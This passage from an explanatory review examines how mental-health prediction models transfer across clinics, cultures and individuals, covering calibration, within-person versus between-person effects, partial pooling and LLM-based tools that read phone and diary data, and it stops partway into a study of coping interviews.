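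Some of the five predictors also overlap with the outcome. Neuroticism questionnaires typically include questions about sadness and worry, the scale for general functioning includes symptoms in its rating, and physical complaints such as tiredness can count towards a depression score. A link that is partly due to similar questions should hold almost anywhere, but a clinic would learn little from it beyond what the depression questionnaire already shows. Richter and colleagues partly checked for this and report that a model without neuroticism and general functioning still transferred well, so overlap with those two doesn't fully explain the transfer.

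Neither a correlation nor an AUC changes if a model rates everyone too high by the same amount. The result therefore shows that the model could still rank patients in the new setting, but it doesn't show whether the predicted scores were right.

The model's predictions correlated less strongly with severity after treatment, at 0.50 overall and 0.20 in a group of outpatients whose treatment lasted 614 days on average. Richter and colleagues say clinicians should not treat the model as ready to guide decisions.

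### Predicting a condition and predicting a change

Drug trials suggest a similar distinction between how ill a patient will be and how much treatment will change their symptoms. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) trained models on each of two antipsychotic trials and tested them on the other. One trial included 594 people with established schizophrenia, and the other 323 people in Europe with a first episode of psychosis.

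The models that predicted who would be in remission after three months transferred between the two trials. The model trained on established patients had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in its own trial and 63.5% in the other, while the model trained on first-episode patients had 62.4% in its own trial and 65.7% in the other. But models that predicted the percentage change in symptoms were poor in both trials, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23, and those that predicted a 25% reduction did not transfer at all.

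A patient who starts with mild symptoms needs less improvement to reach remission, so a model can predict remission partly from how ill people are at the start. Symptom scores before treatment were among the most important predictors. Predicting how much symptoms will change requires more than starting severity, such as knowing who responds to the drug, and the models seem to have learned little about that.

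This doesn't fully explain why Chekroud and colleagues failed to predict remission, since they had symptom scores too. Their patients had four weeks to improve instead of three months. Coutts and colleagues also had results from tests of memory and thinking speed, which proved useful. And they tested only two transfers, compared with 20 between single trials in the earlier study.

The predicted risks themselves did not transfer well. Coutts and colleagues grouped patients by predicted risk and averaged the gap between predicted and observed rates. An average gap of 0.1 or less counts as good. For the model trained on the established patients, it grew from 0.16 in the model's own trial to 0.23 in the other. The model underestimated the risk of not reaching remission in its own trial but overestimated it in the new group, so a doctor using it there would have been too pessimistic.

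Results for antidepressants are similar. *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* tested methods developed on STAR*D, a large American study, on Canadian patients. The methods predicted remission about as well as in cross-validation, but predicted response, meaning a sufficiently large improvement, less well. *Generalizability of treatment outcome prediction* reports AUCs of 0.62 and 0.67 for predicting response in an American trial, using models trained on clinical information and scans of brain activity from a Canadian one. These predictions are better than guessing, but would give a doctor little help in choosing a drug for one patient.

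### How far accuracy falls in other studies

The size of the drop varies widely. According to Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues, AUCs from internal validation typically lie between about 0.80 and 0.88, while external results are scarce and usually lower. The brain-recording model they cite fell from 0.99 to 0.73, but the initial figure was implausibly high. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* cites a review that found no suicide-prediction study in which researchers trained a model at one site and tested it at another.

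*Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* (Mok, Cheng and Chu, 2025) reviewed 14 studies, four of which had external validation. Accuracy fell in all four, but by very different amounts. One model used cognitive tests to predict how well people with schizophrenia would function socially, and its balanced accuracy dropped from 78.9% to 59.3%. Another model predicted symptoms and functioning three and six years ahead, and its accuracy fell by only 2.3%.

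The size of the studies may explain part of this contrast. The first model learned from 70 patients and the second study had 523, so luck or overfitting is more likely to have raised the first model's accuracy of 78.9%. The more stable model's reported accuracy was lower, between 62% and 68%. The first model's test group also came from a trial of training in social skills such as reading emotions. If the training worked, some patients would have done better than their early test results suggested, which is a change in P(y|x).

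A model can lose accuracy even between two rounds of the same research project. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* describes models that predicted which young people at high risk would develop psychosis. The models were up to 90% accurate on data from the third round of a North American study. On data from the second round, they did better than chance, but not well enough for clinical use. The participants in the two rounds differed on most of the features that the models used.

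Models based on phone data also transfer poorly. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes GLOBEM, a benchmark based on four yearly studies that followed students for ten weeks with phones and wearables. Its creators compared algorithms for detecting depression, including some designed to find patterns that hold across datasets, and found that results within one dataset differed substantially from results on another. *OAK-Mind* also cites a study in which location data predicted depression much less well in a large, varied sample than in a small group of students. Students on one campus share a timetable and a few buildings, so a missed routine is easier to spot than in a sample that mixes shift workers, parents and retired people.

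### Faces in different settings

Two studies from 2026 tested models for detecting depression from facial movements and head position, which software measured from video. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 128 Germans with depression and 128 healthy volunteers. In the first part of the session, these participants watched videos of themselves and emotional words on a phone. The study also used American interviews from an extended version of DAIC-WOZ.

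A model trained on the first part of the German sessions reached an AUC of 0.70 on the American test interviews. This was the best of seven set-ups, the worst of which reached 0.55. Only 17 of the 56 people in the test had depression. A model trained on other American interviews did worse on the same test (AUC 0.58), which suggests these figures are quite uncertain. Attempts to predict exact depression scores mostly failed. Sadeghi and colleagues think the task matters most, because watching a screen is more like listening in an interview than deliberately changing one's expression is. But country, language and task all changed together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

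In the reverse direction, one model trained on the American interviews ranked a group of Germans perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but its macro-F1 was only 0.33. A model would get that score by putting everyone in the same category when half of them are depressed. The test group had 13 people at most, so the perfect ranking may be luck. The low macro-F1 makes sense, though, because only about a quarter of the Americans had depression, compared with half of the Germans, so the model's predicted probabilities were too low for the threshold it used. A lower threshold would have corrected this.

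The drop was harder to repair in *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026), which compared 148 mothers talking through a family problem with their child and 50 patients whom clinicians interviewed about their depression. The main models had a balanced accuracy of 58% to 63% when trained and tested on the same kind of conversation. When models were trained on one kind and tested on the other, every result was between 45% and 54%. One model trained on the patients' face and head movements classed all the mothers as depressed.

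The definition of depression changed as well as the type of conversation. The researchers compared depressed mothers, who had a history of treatment and current symptoms, with mothers who had neither. The patients had all started with a diagnosis of depression, and they counted as depressed if their symptoms were still severe enough on the day. A model that learns to tell more severe from less severe depression may not be able to tell people with either from healthy people.

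### Adapting a model to a new clinic

A clinic can use a model as it is, recalibrate it, retrain it on local patients or build a new one. The most detailed comparison of these options in mental health concerns a model that predicts crises, such as suicide attempts and self-harm. Garriga, Mas and colleagues developed it in England to estimate each patient's risk of a crisis over the next 28 days (*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, 2022). It had an AUC of 0.797 and a sensitivity of 58%.

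In the post *Predicting mental health crises… will it work for MY patients?*, researchers describe how they later took the English models to a private hospital in Chicago. The original data covered about 17,000 patients of the public health service, and the Chicago data covered about 3,000 people who had been in hospital. The researchers tried the English models, adapted and retrained some of them on Chicago data, and built new models with the same methods.

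The researchers report that all the approaches worked well. A hospital with no usable past records could start with the English model, and one with records could retrain it. If a contract prevents a hospital from copying the model, the hospital can still copy the method. The researchers expect a model built for one hospital to improve results further, especially if it can use clinical notes. If the English model works unchanged in Chicago, the patterns it learned hold in both places, but if only a newly trained model works there, only the method has transferred.

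In a typical week, about 30 of the 3,000 patients were at very high risk of a crisis within four weeks. The 100 patients with the highest scores included seven or eight of them, while a random 100 would include one. Staff who contacted the 100 highest-scoring patients would still miss about three-quarters of those at very high risk.

The post estimates that the system could mitigate or prevent more than 360 crises a year, or about seven a week. That is too optimistic, because each prediction covers four weeks, so the same crisis can be counted several times, and because the estimate assumes that contacting a patient helps. All the patients in the study also had at least one crisis during it. A hospital can't know in advance which patients will have one, so crises would be rarer among the patients it monitors.

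Recalibration needs the least local data, because it estimates only one or two numbers. Forty labelled patients were enough to make a clear difference to LLM ratings of depression. However, a clinic can't recalibrate a forecast until it knows the outcomes. For a six-year risk of psychosis, the first complete results take six years, and the patients and services may have changed again by then.

Retraining can also improve how the model ranks patients, because it corrects the weights. Su and colleagues got this improvement when they adjusted their brain-scan network using some patients from each new site. Retraining needs more patients than recalibration because it involves estimating many more numbers. With too few patients, the model will overfit to the new clinic instead of the old one.

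Training on several sites from the start might avoid some of this work, because the model should rely less on the habits of any one hospital, though Chekroud and colleagues gained nothing by combining four trials. In *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, de Jong, Moons and colleagues point out that the usual methods ignore differences between places in how predictors relate to the outcome. Pooling then gives a predictor an average weight that may suit none of the places. Chekroud and colleagues suggest using newer training methods that give more weight to predictors that work consistently across settings.

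Other methods try to adapt a model to a new group automatically. *Domain adaptive uplift modeling across heterogeneous mental health cohorts* tested one that ranks people by how much they might benefit from support. It gave useful rankings for medical students and people in quarantine, but not for a third new population. The researchers advise treating such rankings only as a reason for a clinician to look more closely.

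Using fewer predictors is a simpler precaution. It reduces the room for overfitting and leaves a new clinic with fewer things to measure in the same way. Richter and colleagues' five-variable model generalised well to new patients. Coutts and colleagues predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 65.3% from only eight or nine items, although they tested that version on more patients from one of the original trials. A model with few predictors can still fail, because even one predictor can mean something different in a new place. Fixed facts such as age are less likely to change meaning than records of staff decisions, such as whether to admit a patient.

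A large health service can also build a model from data on its own past patients and test it on later ones, so that the model isn't used in a new setting. Chekroud and colleagues call this a limited but practical option. Repeated tests would show whether accuracy was drifting over time, but the model may still fail in other services.

Ji and colleagues avoid training on patients. Their system, OAK-Mind, gives an LLM a person's earlier questionnaire score and phone data from two periods, with the two assessments at least 50 days apart. Separate copies of the LLM examine changes in sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use, using published findings about how each relates to depression or anxiety. Another copy combines their conclusions, and a last one predicts whether the person's score has improved, worsened or stayed the same. The system matched or beat the best conventional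 models, which had trained on extra labelled data. It can't overfit the students of one university because it doesn't train on their data. But the published findings it uses mostly describe averages over many people and may not apply to an individual. For example, someone might start spending more evenings at home because they are becoming depressed or because they have a new baby.

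## Why a pattern across people may not hold within one person

A tool that tracks one patient has to tell that patient's bad days from their good ones. Most models instead learn how people with worse symptoms differ from people with milder ones. A pattern that holds across people can be absent, or even reversed, in one person over time.

### Staying at home more, and a day at home

Suppose an app records how many hours three people spend at home each day and asks them every evening to rate their depression from 0 to 10.

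| | Usual hours at home | Usual score | Score on a day with four extra hours at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 18 | 6 | 5 |

Across the three people, scores are two points higher for every four extra hours at home. Statisticians call this a between-person effect, because it links people's averages. A model that had learned this pattern would predict a score of 8 for Carla on a day when she spends 22 hours at home, and the app would raise an alarm. She actually scores 5, which is better than usual for her, perhaps because she finds company tiring.

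A within-person effect links changes in one person's behaviour to changes in the same person's score. Here, extra time at home goes with a higher score for Ana, a lower score for Carla and no change for Ben. The three effects average to zero, so even a study that measured each effect correctly and then averaged them would describe only Ben.

The between-person effect is still useful for screening. If a clinic can assess only one of the three, it should choose Carla, and it could identify her from her hours at home. But using that effect to decide which of her days are bad is a mistake.

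### When a group finding applies to an individual

The Dutch psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that psychologists routinely apply group findings to individuals without checking the condition that would justify it. This condition, called ergodicity, is that following one person for long enough gives the same statistics as measuring many people once. It requires everyone to follow the same pattern, with the same average, spread and links between behaviour and symptoms, and it requires that pattern to stay the same over time. Ana, Ben and Carla don't meet the first requirement, and anyone who recovers during treatment doesn't meet the second.

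People with depression are unlikely to follow one pattern. *Beyond Detection* (Adler, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 3,703 people with major depression in which only 1.8% had the most common combination of symptoms. When people with different symptoms get worse, different phone data will probably change. People also answer questionnaires differently. Some report a brief recent low even when the form asks about the past two weeks, so the same change in behaviour can go with a higher score in one person and an unchanged score in another.

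A tool can still be useful without strict ergodicity. If an extra hour at home raised everybody's score by the same amount, an app could apply that finding to anyone whose usual score it knew, even though people's usual scores differ. It therefore helps to separate a person's usual score from the effect of a change in behaviour.

### One equation, fitted in different ways

A simple model does this:

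y_it = a_i + b_i x_it + e_it

Here y_it is the score of person i on day t, and x_it is how many more hours than usual that person spent at home. The person's usual score is a_i, the change in score with each extra hour is b_i, and e_it covers everything else that affected the score that day. For Carla, a is 6 and b is −0.25, so four extra hours at home give a score of 6 − 1, or 5. A real model uses many behaviours instead of one, each with its own b.

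Methods of personalisation differ in what they assume about a and b:

| Method | Usual score (a) | Effect of behaviour (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Group model | The same for everyone | The same for everyone |
| Personal baseline | Each person's own average | Zero |
| Personal baseline with a shared effect | Each person's own average | The same for everyone |
| Partial pooling | Each person's own, pulled towards the group's | Each person's own, pulled towards the group's |
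| Fully person-specific model | Estimated from that person's data alone | Estimated from that person's data alone |

Group models usually use the raw number of hours instead of the difference from a person's usual number, so their single coefficient b mixes the between-person and within-person effects.

The personal baseline uses no sensors and predicts that a person will score their own past average every day. If a tracking tool is no more accurate than this baseline, the phone data hasn't helped it predict that person's good and bad days.

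Partial pooling is a compromise. For the usual score, it works like this:

estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of days of data, and the constant k is the variance of a person's daily scores around their own average, divided by the variance of people's averages around the group's. If the two variances are equal, k is 1. Suppose k is 1, Carla's scores average 6 and the group's average is 4. After one day, w is one half and the estimate is 5. After nine days, w is nine tenths and the estimate is 5.8. Neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, so in practice the estimate takes longer to move towards a person's own average.

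The same method pulls each person's b towards the group's, but estimating a person's own b takes more data. If someone spends the same number of hours at home every day, their data can't show the effect of a change in those hours, however long the app runs.

Researchers often personalise more crudely, by giving a flexible model a code that identifies each person as an extra input. The model can then learn the usual level of each person in the training data and, with enough data, how behaviour affects each of them.

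### Accuracy across people and within them

Studies of daily mood often report R², the share of the variation in scores that a model explains. One version divides the model's total squared error by the total squared error from always predicting the average, then subtracts the result from 1. Zero means the model predicts no better than the average, and a negative value means it predicts worse.

R² depends heavily on whose average is used to calculate it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each score one point above their usual level on one day and one point below it on the next, and a model predicts their usual level both times. The model is always wrong by one point, and its predictions don't distinguish the good day from the bad one. Over the six scores, its squared errors add up to 6 and the squared differences from the overall average of 4 add up to 22, so R² is 1 − 6/22, or 0.73. For Carla alone,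 the same predictions give an R² of zero when it is calculated using her own average.

*Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports such a gap in real data. The researchers collected 7,680 text entries from 97 adolescents aged 12 to 18 in the Boston area, some of whom had a reduced ability to feel pleasure. Several times a day, the participants rated how sad, nervous and angry they felt, each from 0 to 4. They also wrote a sentence or two about what was on their mind and about their best and worst moments since the last survey. Software counted types of words and grouped the entries by topic, while the LLM GPT-4 rated the emotions in them. The researchers then used random forests and elastic net to predict the participants' own ratings from these features.

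When the researchers pooled everyone's entries, the group models' R² (defined here as the squared correlation between predictions and ratings) ranged from 0.11 to 0.38, depending on the emotion and the method. When they calculated R² separately for each participant, the averages were only 0.06 to 0.11. The best pooled result, from a random forest predicting overall negative mood, dropped from 0.38 to 0.10. Much of its apparent success must therefore have come from separating generally unhappy adolescents from generally happy ones. The model's R² for individual participants ranged from zero to 0.41.

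Fisher and colleagues also built a separate model for each participant. The average R² was about the same, at 0.06 to 0.10, but the typical error was smaller, at 0.47 to 0.76 points compared with 0.52 to 0.88 for the group models. A model trained on one person gets that person's usual level roughly right, which reduces the error without affecting the correlation. The smaller error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person-specific models followed changes in mood more closely.

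The group models' predictions of overall negative mood also correlated significantly with the ratings of more participants (53 to 56 of the 97) than the person-specific models' predictions did (42 to 47). GPT-4's ratings correlated significantly with those of 55 participants, even though it was not fitted to these adolescents' data, but its typical error was larger, at 0.85 points. Fisher and colleagues suggest that group models make up for ignoring individual differences by learning many weak but common patterns from far more data.

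### Models that relearn a person's average

Phone data show this problem even more clearly. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 students aged 18 to 21 at the University of Colorado Boulder for up to a year. Once a day, the students rated their sadness, interest, happiness, irritability and stress from 0 to 100. Their iPhones recorded location, movement and screen use, which the researchers turned into 21 features. After removing days with too little data, the researchers had 2,786 records, about 116 per student.

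The researchers used XGBoost throughout but varied what it knew about each student. These are the ranges of R² across the five ratings, with all students' predictions pooled:

| Information given to the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Phone data only | 0.14 to 0.38 |
| Phone data and a code for each student | 0.18 to 0.49 |
| The code only | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Phone data only, tested on new students | −0.11 to 0.01 |

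A model given only a code identifying each student did as well as one that also had that day's phone data. The code let the model learn each student's usual rating, and the phone data added almost nothing. In the first row, the model given only phone data was tested on the same students it was trained on, so it could partly recognise them by their habits, as in Saeb and colleagues' walking example. Its apparent success disappeared with new students.

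The person-specific models did best on pooled R², at 0.22 to 0.54. But when the researchers calculated R² separately for each test and averaged the results, it was negative for all five ratings, between −0.16 and −0.06. They suggest that each student supplied too little data for a reliable test. The researchers also fitted models to each student with the phone data blanked out, so that the models could do little more than predict the student's average. These had a pooled R² of 0.16 to 0.50 and averaged between −0.08 and −0.04 on the separate tests, slightly better than the models that used the phone data. The high pooled figures therefore came mainly from differences in students' usual levels, as in the calculation for Ana, Ben and Carla.

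This casts doubt on some of the gains that other studies attribute to personalisation. In the College Experience data on Dartmouth students, Feng and colleagues found that adding a code for each student raised macro-F1 by 0.11 to 0.36 in every non-LLM model. A simple neural network gained the most, rising from 0.18, the score for always answering "normal", to 0.54. It found no severe cases without the code, but with it did exactly as well on them as the much more complex Transformer, which would make sense if both networks had mostly learned which few students usually had severe symptoms.

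Feng and colleagues think that the code lets a model learn a student's normal behaviour and notice departures from it. This may be partly true, but showing it would require a comparison with each student's most common category. Including the code in the prompt made little difference for LLMs, changing macro-F1 by between −0.04 and +0.06, even after further training on the students' data.

*Developing personalized algorithms for sensing mental health symptoms in daily life* (Timmons, Tutul and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study that collected about 14 million data points from the smart devices of 35 families over 60 days. Personalised models consistently detected symptoms better than general ones, though how well they worked depended on the person and the symptom. The same uncertainty applies here, since the personalised models could have done better because behaviour meant different things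 in different people, or simply because they had learned who usually felt worse.

A model can also learn a person's usual level from their recent scores, without a code. In *From Detection to Forecasting*, Gala, Sprigler and colleagues used records from 121 of the Dartmouth students. Their models predicted the category of a student's next weekly questionnaire score from the previous four scores and summaries of the student's phone data. They tested group models on students outside the training set, and the best, XGBoost, was right 77.7% of the time. Its F1 scores for the four categories average about 0.60, close to the 0.58 of Feng and colleagues' best model, whose training data included the students it was tested on. The studies selected students differently, but recent scores seem to be a good substitute for a code, and they work for new people.

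Gala and colleagues also trained models on one student at a time. The best type of model was right 74.4% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% between students. Accuracy tended to be lower for students whose scores varied more (a strong correlation of −0.89). The models did best with students whose scores hardly changed, for whom repeating last week's answer would also work well and a forecast is least useful.

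A tool that learns only each person's average symptom severity can still have some use. A university counselling service, for example, might want to start by contacting the students who usually have severe symptoms. But a few short questionnaires would identify those students without months of location tracking. Such a tool also can't warn of an episode in someone who is usually well.

### Beating a person's own average

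The MONDY study in Germany used each person's own average as the baseline for judging predictions. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, followed 15 adults with recurrent major depression for up to a year. Every evening, participants rated their low mood and their loss of interest from 0 to 10 each, for a total of up to 20. A smartwatch and a phone app recorded their movement, heart rate variability, sleep, calls, app use and the sound of their voice.

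The researchers built separate models for each person, using elastic net (a linear method) and random forests (a non-linear one). Each model used 130 features, trained on at least 60 days of data, and then predicted the daily scores for up to 30 days that followed. The baseline always predicted the person's average score over the training days.

The analysis excluded four participants who had fewer than 90 usable days. Among the other 11, linear models predicted better than the person's own average for eight people. Random forests also did so for eight, seven of whom were the same people. Neither type of model beat the person's own average for the other two.

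Most of the improvements were very small. In six of the eight people for whom the linear models worked, they reduced the average error by less than a quarter of a point on the 20-point scale. The reductions for the other two were 0.76 and 1.23 points. The researchers had planned to count a model as successful only if its R² was at least 0.30 and its average error was below one point. No participant's models met both criteria, so the researchers switched to a statistical test of whether a model beat the person's average at all. They report the change openly, and the new test is a sensible way to look for any signal. But it sets a much lower standard, and the researchers say their results don't support clinical use yet.

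No type of sensor dominated for every participant. In the linear models, the regularity of movement was among the more influential features for almost everyone, while heart rate variability stood out for two people and app use for another. Other studies also found large individual differences. In Fisher and colleagues' study of adolescents, one felt worse when writing about family, another when writing about the past, and a third when writing about work. In the Dartmouth data, the importance of time spent on foot ranged from 0.02 in one student's model to 0.98 in another's, on a scale where 1 means the model used nothing else.

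Some of this variety is probably due to chance. With 130 features and a few months of data, two models trained on different halves of the same person's record might also rely on different features. Phanord and colleagues' person-specific models ranked behaviours differently for each student, but predicted no better than the students' averages. A personal list of warning signs is therefore of little use unless the model that produced it has predicted later data better than the person's average did.

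### How much data one person has to supply

A person-specific model can't make predictions for new users because they haven't supplied any scores yet. Fisher and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than 30 entries, and the MONDY models needed at least 60 days of training data, which is too long for someone who has just started treatment to wait for a first prediction.

A group model can make predictions from the first day. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* makes this point about its own group models, which had low accuracy, and treats them as a starting point for personalisation. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of stress in which the group model was more accurate at first but person-specific models overtook it as data accumulated, which suggests switching once there is enough data from the person. In another study they cite, person-specific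 models predicted stress significantly for at most 23% of people, compared with up to 55% for group models. For a few people, though, the person-specific models were far more accurate.

One answer is to choose whichever model works best for each person. When Fisher and colleagues did this, predicted emotions correlated significantly with actual emotions for 91% to 95% of participants, depending on the emotion. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers reported the best of several results for each participant. A fairer test would choose each person's model using earlier entries and measure its accuracy on later ones.

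Another approach is to borrow data from similar people. Adler and colleagues describe studies that improved predictions by training separate models for groups of similar people, or by adding a little of each person's data to the group's training set. But this doesn't work if the group is too small. When Gala and colleagues trained six standard methods on only the one student whose behaviour most resembled the new student's, accuracy was between 51% and 60%, no better than always answering "normal". The same methods were 76% to 78% accurate when trained on everyone.

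Adjusting a group model to each person, known as fine-tuning, can also make it less accurate. In Gala and colleagues' study, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a linear model from 77.2% to 73.2% and left the Transformer's almost unchanged. The researchers had to use a different fitting procedure for the linear model, which may account for part of the drop. They also adjusted the models after every new weekly score, so a few unusual weeks may have had too much influence. Partial pooling protects against this because it moves away from the group's values only as fast as the person's own data justify. Fisher and colleagues recommend that future studies test hybrids of group and individual models.

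### When a person's own pattern changes

Even a year of data may not give reliable values for a person's a and b, because both can change. A new drug may lift someone's mood permanently, which changes a. A new job may turn a day at home from a sign of withdrawal into an ordinary working day, which changes b. Schreynemackers and colleagues note that a fixed model can then predict less accurately than the person's average, even if the sensor data were useful for part of the time.

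An average of earlier scores can go out of date, which makes it easier for a model to predict more accurately than that average. In MONDY, the model reduced average error by 1.23 points for the participant whose predictions improved most, mainly because the earlier average had become a very poor guide to that person's later scores.

The models' features also included the day of the week, the month and the time since the study began, which were relatively important in the linear models. Schreynemackers and colleagues think that elapsed time mostly captured gradual changes in symptoms. If so, some of the improvement over the baseline came from extending a trend rather than from phone or watch data. Comparing the models with one that used only these time features would be a stricter test. In four participants, indicators of missing data also contributed noticeably to the linear models. People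 may stop wearing the watch or making recordings because they are getting worse or because they are bored with the study.

Regular updates can keep a model current, but each one needs new questionnaire scores. Even if a tool is meant to spare patients from questionnaires, they still have to fill one in from time to time, because there is no other way to check whether its predictions have become wrong.

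Updating also affects alerts that depend on a person's own normal level. In *Identifying risk factors for drug use recurrence with ecological momentary assessment*, a feasibility trial with people in recovery from drug use, models trained on each person's own data predict the risk of craving, anxiety, stress and depression. The system checks for a rise of more than 1.5 standard deviations in someone's predicted risk. Whether it finds one depends on the comparison period. Suppose a person's depression score climbs by 0.1 points a day for two months, a total of 6 points, and an app compares each day with the average of the previous 14. The score is never more than about 0.75 points above that average. If the person's daily scores normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the increase would not trigger an alert. Comparing each day with a fixed period when the person was well would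 detect it. But if an app tracks behaviour instead of scores, using a fixed period would also keep triggering alerts after a harmless change of routine, such as starting to work from home.

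## How life circumstances and culture change what a symptom means

A person-specific model can detect that someone's behaviour has changed, but the same change can have very different causes. Suppose a graduate student normally sleeps seven and a half hours a night and walks 8,000 steps a day. For the past week, her watch has recorded five hours and 2,000 steps. At least five explanations would fit:

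| Explanation | Facts that would support it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | The change began with revision, and she still enjoys seeing friends | Check again when the exams are over |
| A new baby | The baby wakes her, and she sleeps when someone else takes over | Arrange practical help and ask about her mood |
| Grief | Someone close to her has just died | Offer support and stay in touch |
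| Flu | She has a fever and aches | Let her rest |
| Depression | She has felt low or lost interest in things most of the time for at least two weeks | Arrange a full assessment |

The sensor data are identical in every row. She could be both bereaved and depressed, so finding one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

### What a clinician would ask

A clinician would ask how long the problem has lasted, because a single bad week is too short for a diagnosis of major depression. They would usually then ask about impairment, such as whether she can still study, look after herself and get on with people. Recent events matter for the reasons in the table, and medication matters because some drugs disturb sleep and others make people drowsy. Culture affects which complaints people mention and what their behaviour means. An evening at home may be lonely for someone who lives alone but sociable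 for someone who lives with three generations of family. The clinician also needs to know what is usual for her, because some people always sleep five hours.

Adler and colleagues interviewed 21 mental health clinicians. One wondered whether a patient who got up 20 times a night was very anxious or had an enlarged prostate. Another had treated a seven-year-old who was always tired but insisted that she stayed in bed all night. A motion sensor on her wrist was useful because someone then found out that she was up playing with the dogs. Her mother moved the dogs out of the room, and two weeks later the girl was sleeping well.

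A tool can obtain such information from questionnaires, short diary entries and the person's earlier records. Questionnaires give clear answers, but only to the questions on the form. A diary entry may mention an exam or a funeral that no questionnaire covers. Earlier records can show how the person felt on similar days. An LLM can combine all of this with general clinical knowledge, such as the finding that depressed people often go out less. It still needs the personal information, because general knowledge can't explain why this student stayed in this week.

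### Comparing two periods in one person's life

Ji and colleagues built OAK-Mind to avoid training on patients. The system relies mainly on general knowledge and a person's past. It starts from a student's answers to two questions about depression or two about anxiety, and compares two 14-day periods of phone and watch data.

Separate copies of GPT-5.4 each examine one kind of behaviour, guided by published findings. The copy that examines movement between places, for example, is given the finding that someone recovering from depression may go out slightly more or have a steadier routine. Another copy combines their conclusions. The last copy then estimates how the student would now answer the two questions, adds up the answers and compares the total with the earlier total.

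With three possible outcomes (improved, stable or worse), guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 33%. For depression, OAK-Mind reached 57% on 124 students from the GLOBEM studies and 52% on 40 Dartmouth students, compared with 46% and 44% for the best conventional models. For anxiety, OAK-Mind was only about one percentage point ahead in each group.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the published findings, accuracy fell by only one to four points, and the macro-F1 for depression in GLOBEM rose slightly. Four points is fewer than two people in the group of 40 students. Giving all the behaviours to a single copy of the model had a larger effect in GLOBEM, lowering balanced accuracy for depression from 57% to 49%. In one case, a student was sleeping worse but moving around more, and the depression score had stayed at zero. The single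 copy gave most weight to the sleep and wrongly predicted a decline, while the full system correctly predicted no change.

Every version included the student's earlier score, which may be the most useful personal context. A student who starts at zero can't improve, and one who starts near the maximum has little room to get worse, so the earlier score alone gives some indication of the likely direction of change. Comparing these versions with a model that used only the earlier score would show how much the phone data added.

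OAK-Mind also has no information about life events. If the first period falls in a quiet part of the term and the second in exam week, it has to interpret the difference without knowing about the exams. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the system might correctly describe someone as moving around less when the person could explain that they had an injury or a new schedule.

### Letting the model look things up

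Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, gave an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, access to diaries as well as phone data from 50 cancer survivors. The survivors had answered short surveys three times a day for five weeks, 4,112 surveys in all. For each survey, the model predicted whether the person's positive and negative moods were high by their own standards, whether they wanted to change how they felt, and whether they were available for support.

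The model starts with a profile of the person, notes on earlier predictions and, in some tests, the diary entry from the current survey. It can then use eight tools. Two summarise the day and list its events in order, and two retrieve data from a particular sensor, either as totals or event by event. Another compares a measurement with the person's average at that time of day. The other three retrieve the person's recent survey answers, their most similar past days, and similar cases from other participants, along with how those people felt. The model usually makes 6 to 12 requests before it answers.

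The researchers compared this with a simpler set-up in which the same LLM received one fixed summary. The figures are balanced accuracies averaged over the four predictions:

| | Without the current diary entry | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed summary | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Model chooses what to look up | 63.7% | 72.5% |

The diary entry added about nine points in both set-ups. When the model could look things up, the entry improved predictions of each mood by 12.5 points and of the wish to feel different by 9.2, but predictions of availability by only one, probably because people write more about their feelings than about whether they have a free moment. A much simpler model, trained on about 16,000 surveys from other participants, reached 66.4% using phone data and diary entries, so a good part of the result doesn't require an LLM.

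Letting the model choose what to look up raised accuracy by about 12 points, but it is hard to tell why. With tools, the model could compare behaviour with the person's usual level and request more detail, which the fixed summary did not allow. Having more attempts does not explain the gain, because running the fixed-summary version seven times and taking a majority vote barely narrowed the gap. Removing the notes on earlier predictions lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points for the wish to feel different and made no consistent difference elsewhere. The researchers did not test the effect of removing only the comparison with the person's usual level, which the model used in 61% of predictions.

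As in the studies of daily mood, the pooled results also partly reflect differences between people. For availability, balanced accuracy was 72.2% with everyone's surveys combined but averaged 60.3% when calculated separately for each person. The model could look up each person's earlier answers, so some of its pooled accuracy probably came from learning who was usually available. For the other three predictions, accuracy was only one to five points lower when calculated for each person.

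One entry shows how much personal history can matter. A participant wrote about attending a close friend's funeral and worrying about their mother's health. Their phone recorded two minutes of screen use, compared with a usual rate of about 14 minutes per hour. Many other participants who wrote about grief had wanted to change how they felt, but this person's record suggested that they rarely did. The model relied on that record and correctly predicted that the participant did not want to change how they felt. Wang and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning succeeds.

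The researchers tested the system only on completed surveys, including those for which they withheld the diary entry. People may skip a survey because they feel particularly bad or have left their phone at home, and the system might do worse at those times.

### When signs of coping appear beside symptoms

Context can also lead a model to dismiss real symptoms. Zhu and colleagues, at Kent State University, tested this with 555 interviews in which adults described stressful experiences, how they coped and who supported them. The interviewers did not ask directly about psychiatric symptoms. Each participant had a separate diagnostic interview, the SCID, which provided the labels.

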